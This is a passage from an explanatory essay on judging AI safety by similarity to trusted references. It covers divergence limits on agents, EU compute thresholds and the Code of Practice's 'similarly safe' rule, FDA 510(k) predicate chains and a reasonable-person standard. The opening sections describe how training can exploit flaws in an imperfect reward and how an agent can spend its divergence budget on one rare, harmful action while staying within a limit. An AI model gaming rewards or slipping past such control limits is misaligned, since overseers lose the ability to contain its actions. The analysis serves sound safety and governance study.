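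Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or how to approximate it well enough to rely on. One could train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake about the unsigned transfers. Staying close to humans also limits how far an agent can surpass them, and the paper offers a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible performance.

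### Searching inside the permitted region

Any limit on closeness still permits a range of policies, and training searches that range for the policy with the highest reward. If one permitted policy in a million is harmful, a random choice would almost certainly be harmless, but training will select the harmful policy if it scores highest. A low proportion of harmful policies therefore provides little reassurance, just as the rarity of exceptions to smoothness does not protect against an agent that searches for them.

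An agent with a total KL limit of 20 nats could copy the trusted policy exactly for 999 steps and then use 18.4 nats on one action that the trusted policy takes once in 100 million times. Its average divergence would still be under 0.02 nats per step. The likelihood-ratio bound is stronger because it holds for every policy in the region, so even a perfect search cannot raise the chance of a disaster by more than a factor of c. The search can still exploit errors in the trusted policy's probabilities, as happened with the silent teacher.

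Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of such a search in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2023). They trained language models on an imperfect reward and scored the results with a better one. As the KL divergence from the original model grew, the score from the better reward first rose and then fell, because the search found real improvements early on but increasingly found flaws in the imperfect reward as it continued.

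The result can also vary between training runs with the same penalty. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their chatbot five times with the best KL penalty, four runs gave reasonable results, but in the fifth the trained model beat the original in only 12 per cent of comparisons. With the χ² penalty, the trained model won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons in all five runs. A developer who trained the model only once with the KL penalty might have concluded that the limit was strict enough.

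### Setting the limit from the trusted policy's record

A developer still needs a way to choose the value of c. Prinster and colleagues calculate a limit, β, from the trusted policy's record and the level of risk the user will accept. They cap the new policy's probability of each action at β times the trusted policy's probability, then scale all the probabilities up so that they add up to 1. After scaling, an action's probability can be more than β times its probability under the trusted policy. For example, if the trusted policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the new policy does the reverse, and β is 2, then the capped policy chooses B two-thirds of the time, about 6.7 times as often as the trusted policy.

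The method estimates a capped policy's risk without running the policy. It takes the trusted policy's past runs and gives more weight to those that the capped policy would produce more often than the trusted policy does. The estimated risk is the weighted share of runs that broke a rule. The method then adds an allowance for the next run, as if that run were certain to break a rule and had the largest possible weight. β starts very low, and the method raises it step by step, stopping before the total exceeds the accepted risk.

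The order matters because if a developer estimated the risk of every candidate and then chose the boldest one that looked safe, the choice would favour candidates whose risk the data happened to understate. The developer would be repeating the optimiser's search, this time exploiting errors in the safety estimates.

The method needs a smoothness condition, but a much easier one to meet than Osogami's. The agent's own probabilities must change gradually as β changes, and the way the method applies the cap ensures that they do. Harm may still depend on actions in any way at all. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

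α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the accepted risk and B is the largest possible loss. The last term, ε, measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one past run were replaced by another.

In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles protein design, where many sequences are unusable. Without a limit, the share of unusable proposals soon rose above 80 per cent. The method kept that share at the chosen level. Moderate limits also led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

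In these experiments, the accepted risks were around 0.2 or 0.6. The formula is much less helpful for disasters. If α is one in a million and B is 1, ε = 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the permitted loss, 10,000 times the risk the user accepted. The guarantee is also an average over situations and over the data the developer might have collected, so the risk in a particular situation may be much higher.

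The allowance for the next run also increases the amount of data needed. If the capped policy can make a run 100 times as likely, that run may have a weight of 100, while past runs have an average weight of about 1. With n past runs, the allowance is about 100/(n + 100). To reduce it to one in a million, the developer needs about 100 million runs of the trusted policy without a disaster.

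## Where are AI systems already accepted by similarity, and how has it worked?

Few regulators could require 100 million runs without a disaster before deciding on a product, so some compare it with earlier products instead. European law sorts AI models by the computation used to train them, and a European code of practice lets developers do less for models that resemble one they have already assessed. The United States clears most medical AI as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale.

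### Compute thresholds

Osogami's similarity rule for training computation accepts 10^25 operations because it is one step in the exponent beyond 10^24, which he takes to be strongly acceptable. In the EU's AI Act, by contrast, similarity to the most powerful models brings extra duties. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses.

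The Act's threshold mainly determines who has to produce evidence first. It does not ban models above it or certify those below it. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as publishing a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that some models below the threshold may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many users or because other software extends what they can do. The Commission can place such a model in the stricter class. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about its model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)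 explains.

Proposals to change the threshold also have little to do with a safety record. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the EU's code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the strictest duties. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) reports that they publicly suggested 10^26. The Commission can change the figure, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. On the experts' grounds, the Commission could justify 10^26 just by showing that models slightly above 10^25 are no longer among the most advanced, while on Osogami's it would need evidence that models at 10^25 are safe by a clear margin. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) already uses 10^26, again to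 decide which developers have extra duties.

Training computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. But Osogami acknowledges that thresholds such as 10^25 are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding. Expressing computation as a power of ten also makes large increases look small. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 adds 9 × 10^24 operations, while going from 10^25 to 10^26 also raises the exponent by one but adds ten times as many operations.

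The difference in training computation also leaves out gains from computation at the time of use, which weakens the measure further. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a bank's computers in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attacker has a program that checks whether an attack works. With 300 independent attempts, the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success. The model is the same throughout, so the difference in training computation is zero, and no tolerance can separate one attempt from 300. Osogami adds that researchers know much less about how ability grows with this kind of computation, and that the growth depends heavily on the task and the model.

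Better training methods cause a similar problem. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a new model trained with 10^24 operations may be as capable as an old one trained with 10^25. The good record of older models trained with 10^24 operations is then weak evidence about how the new one will behave.

### The EU's rule for similarly safe models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to Osogami's criterion because it contains an explicit reference set of safe models. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Campos uses Anthropic's models to explain the purpose of the chapter's similarity rule. If Anthropic shows that its largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar protections to the smaller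 Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less to do for those two.

The rule applies to one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. To serve as a *safe reference model* for that risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- The provider put it on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
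- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and protections.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A new model is then *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three more:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may ignore a minor increase in ability that does not materially increase the risk.
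- No known difference between the models could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The distance here is a mixture of test scores and expert judgement, and the tolerance is close to zero. The distance counts only if the new model is more capable than the reference model. If the reference model scores 60 and 45 on two hacking tests and the new model scores 30 and 20, the new model passes this condition even though its scores are far from the reference's. This is mostly *a fortiori* reasoning, and it assumes that less capable models are no more dangerous.

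That assumption can fail, because a smaller model may be easier to trick into ignoring its rules, or more careless with the tools it controls. Such differences count against the new model only if the provider knows of them or has other grounds for concern, so a provider that has looked less carefully may find it easier to get its model accepted. Samwald and colleagues try to correct for this by requiring a wider safety margin when information is missing, but they let the provider decide how much wider.

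The provider of a similarly safe model does not have to arrange tests by independent experts before release, give such experts free access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. The provider can also skip the six-monthly updates required for its most capable models if the model is similarly safe for every risk it has identified. It still has to look for risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office. Dropping the outside tests saves money, but outside testers are well placed to find a difference that the provider missed.

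The rule has two protections against chains of comparisons. A reference model released since July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment, which seems to prevent a model that skipped parts of it from becoming a reference. If a reference model loses its status, the provider of a model that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. The provision does not by itself take the dependent model off the market in the meantime, but other parts of the chapter require action if that model's own risks become unacceptable.

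As of late 2026 the code is still voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models itself, order their withdrawal and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

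It is too early to say how well the similarity rule works, and outsiders may find it hard to tell, because the provider sends its justification to the AI Office and need not publish even a summary. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues more generally that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that providers have partly set, and proposes a public classification of the choices behind their safety claims. For the similarity rule, the important choices would include which benchmarks the provider used and what it counted as a "material" increase in risk.

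Some developers' frameworks have set a number for how much a model may change before it needs new tests. They measured the change in *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set the figure at fourfold. The differences between these figures suggest that nobody had a well-founded estimate of how fast risk grows with computation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits for accumulated fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised these documents.

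The baseline a developer uses matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so two successive doublings made a fourfold increase and led to a new assessment. If it had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could have kept doubling indefinitely without one. Samwald and colleagues require a new assessment when a model's abilities or uses change materially, but set no numerical threshold for updates. Their examples include further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a section on similarly safe models, so the idea may also spread through company policies.

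### Medical devices and their predecessors

The United States has a much longer record of accepting products by similarity. Under a 1976 law, a company can sell many kinds of medical device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the *predicate*. This route takes its name, 510(k), from the section of the law that contains it. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for medical images. About 97 per cent of all the entries had come through 510(k).

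The reference set consists mainly of devices sold before 28 May 1976 and devices the FDA has cleared since. The distance depends on what a device is for and how it works. A new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. Its technology may differ if the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective, and if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety or effectiveness. For example, a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays might use a different neural network from its predicate but find as many fractures in the same test images.

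The main attraction is speed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a full approval. The Court also observed that the shorter review focused on equivalence rather than safety.

In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, criticised the 510(k) process in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*. Its main objection was that nobody had systematically assessed the original devices of 1976 for safety and effectiveness, so equivalence to one of them, or to a later device that traces back to one, could not establish that a new device was safe. The committee recommended replacing 510(k). It did not claim that the devices on sale were generally dangerous, and said that the available information was too poor to tell.

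In Osogami's terms, Congress filled the reference set with whatever devices were on the market, without checking that any had a safety margin. The EU's code also admits older models without a full assessment, but it excludes any that the provider has reasonable grounds to consider unsafe.

A cleared device can immediately become the predicate for the next one, which creates the chains that the EU's code seems to prevent. "The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip" (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, 2013) traces a DePuy artificial hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Those devices included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using. DePuy recalled its artificial hip in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

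Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger studied such chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, in "FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks" (2023). More than a third of the AI devices traced back to devices that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed often along the chain. One program's good record at measuring an organ on a scan is weak evidence that a later program can find a tumour in that organ, even if every change between the two programs looked small.

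Quality can fall along a chain of devices, even though each has to be as safe and effective as its predicate, because every comparison has some statistical uncertainty. Suppose the FDA's reviewers accept a program if the share of fractures it finds is at most two percentage points below its predicate's. If the original program finds 95 per cent of fractures and each successor uses the whole allowance, the tenth successor finds only 75 per cent. Researchers who test drugs call this *biocreep*. Comparing each new program with the original, or with a fixed standard, would prevent it.

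A recall alone does not stop companies from using the recalled device as a predicate, and later devices based on it keep their clearance. In "Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations" (2023), Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined the most serious recalls of 510(k) devices between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 recalled devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 had a predicate with a serious recall of its own, which was 6.4 times the rate among comparable devices that had not been recalled. This suggests that a predicate's record deserves more weight, though it does not prove that the newer devices inherited their faults.

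Branden Lee and colleagues found in "Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices" (2025) that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI medical devices, or about 6 per cent. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, since a company may recall a program over a small software fault, while a program that misses tumours may go unnoticed.

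The FDA declined to abandon 510(k) in 2011. It argued that the process could be improved and that its reviewers do consider safety and effectiveness, since they examine how a new device performs and can ask for clinical data. In 2018 its leaders acknowledged that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and said they wanted companies to use newer ones. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA also advised companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

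Other reforms rely less on resemblance. Since 2019, makers of some well-understood devices have been able to meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with a predicate. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can also approve in advance a plan for future changes to a device. The maker of the fracture program might get permission to retrain it on new images, provided each retrained version still finds at least 94 per cent of fractures in an agreed test. The tolerance then depends on the program's performance, which is closer to what patients care about than how much its code has changed. For changes outside such a plan, the FDA advises makers to compare the new version with the last one it cleared, so that they assess the combined effect of small unreviewed changes.

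### What would a reasonable person have done?

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes that developers and regulators judge AI as American law often judges people, by asking what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Courts usually judge human conduct without a reference set or a tolerance.

Rane distinguishes rules from standards. "Do not drive faster than 25 miles per hour" is a rule, and applies in any weather. "Do not drive too fast in bad weather" is a standard, and the permitted speed depends on the conditions. Osogami's limit on the number of actions is a rule and is easy to check, but a thousand weather reports count the same as a thousand share sales. Under the reasonable person standard, a court could distinguish them by asking what was at stake and what the agent had reason to expect.

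A reasonable person is not the same as an average person. In Rane's example, an average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, but a reasonable one would not take that risk. Holding an agent to the reasonable person standard therefore differs from keeping it close to a trusted policy. An agent that perfectly imitated ordinary drivers would text as often as they do, and a court would still find it negligent.

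In cases of accidental harm, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected. Judge Learned Hand expressed one version of the test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an agent can check a copy of some records for a penny before deleting the originals. If the copy is faulty once in 10,000 times and losing the records would cost £20,000, the expected loss is £2, so the agent should check. Leaving out a note in a log might change the sequence of actions just as much, but it would not be negligent if nobody needed the note.

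The standard also removes the need to find out what an AI "really" intended. Rane cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for false information its chatbot had given a customer. The outcome depended on how a reasonable customer would understand the chatbot's words, not on how the program produced them.

Rane argues that the standard works well in practice because few disputes reach court, which suggests people mostly agree on what is reasonable. This evidence is fairly weak, since people also avoid court because lawyers are expensive. Judges still rely partly on similarity, because they try to decide new cases consistently with old ones. But they can explain which circumstances made an earlier case different, whereas a fixed distance reflects only the features its designers included.

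The standard is harder to apply to the catastrophes that concern Osogami. Courts normally apply it after someone has been harmed, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Developers could apply it in advance, as Rane recommends, by testing models for reasonable behaviour and training them towards it. They would still have to judge which harms are foreseeable, and there is no human precedent for how much care a million-step plan requires.

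AI agents also differ from people in what they can easily do. A person could not reasonably inspect each of 55,550 files before deleting them, but an agent might do so in minutes. If a court expects only as much checking as a human could manage, it will excuse mistakes that the agent could have avoided with little effort, but if it expects more, it will have to decide how much without an ordinary person's conduct as a guide.
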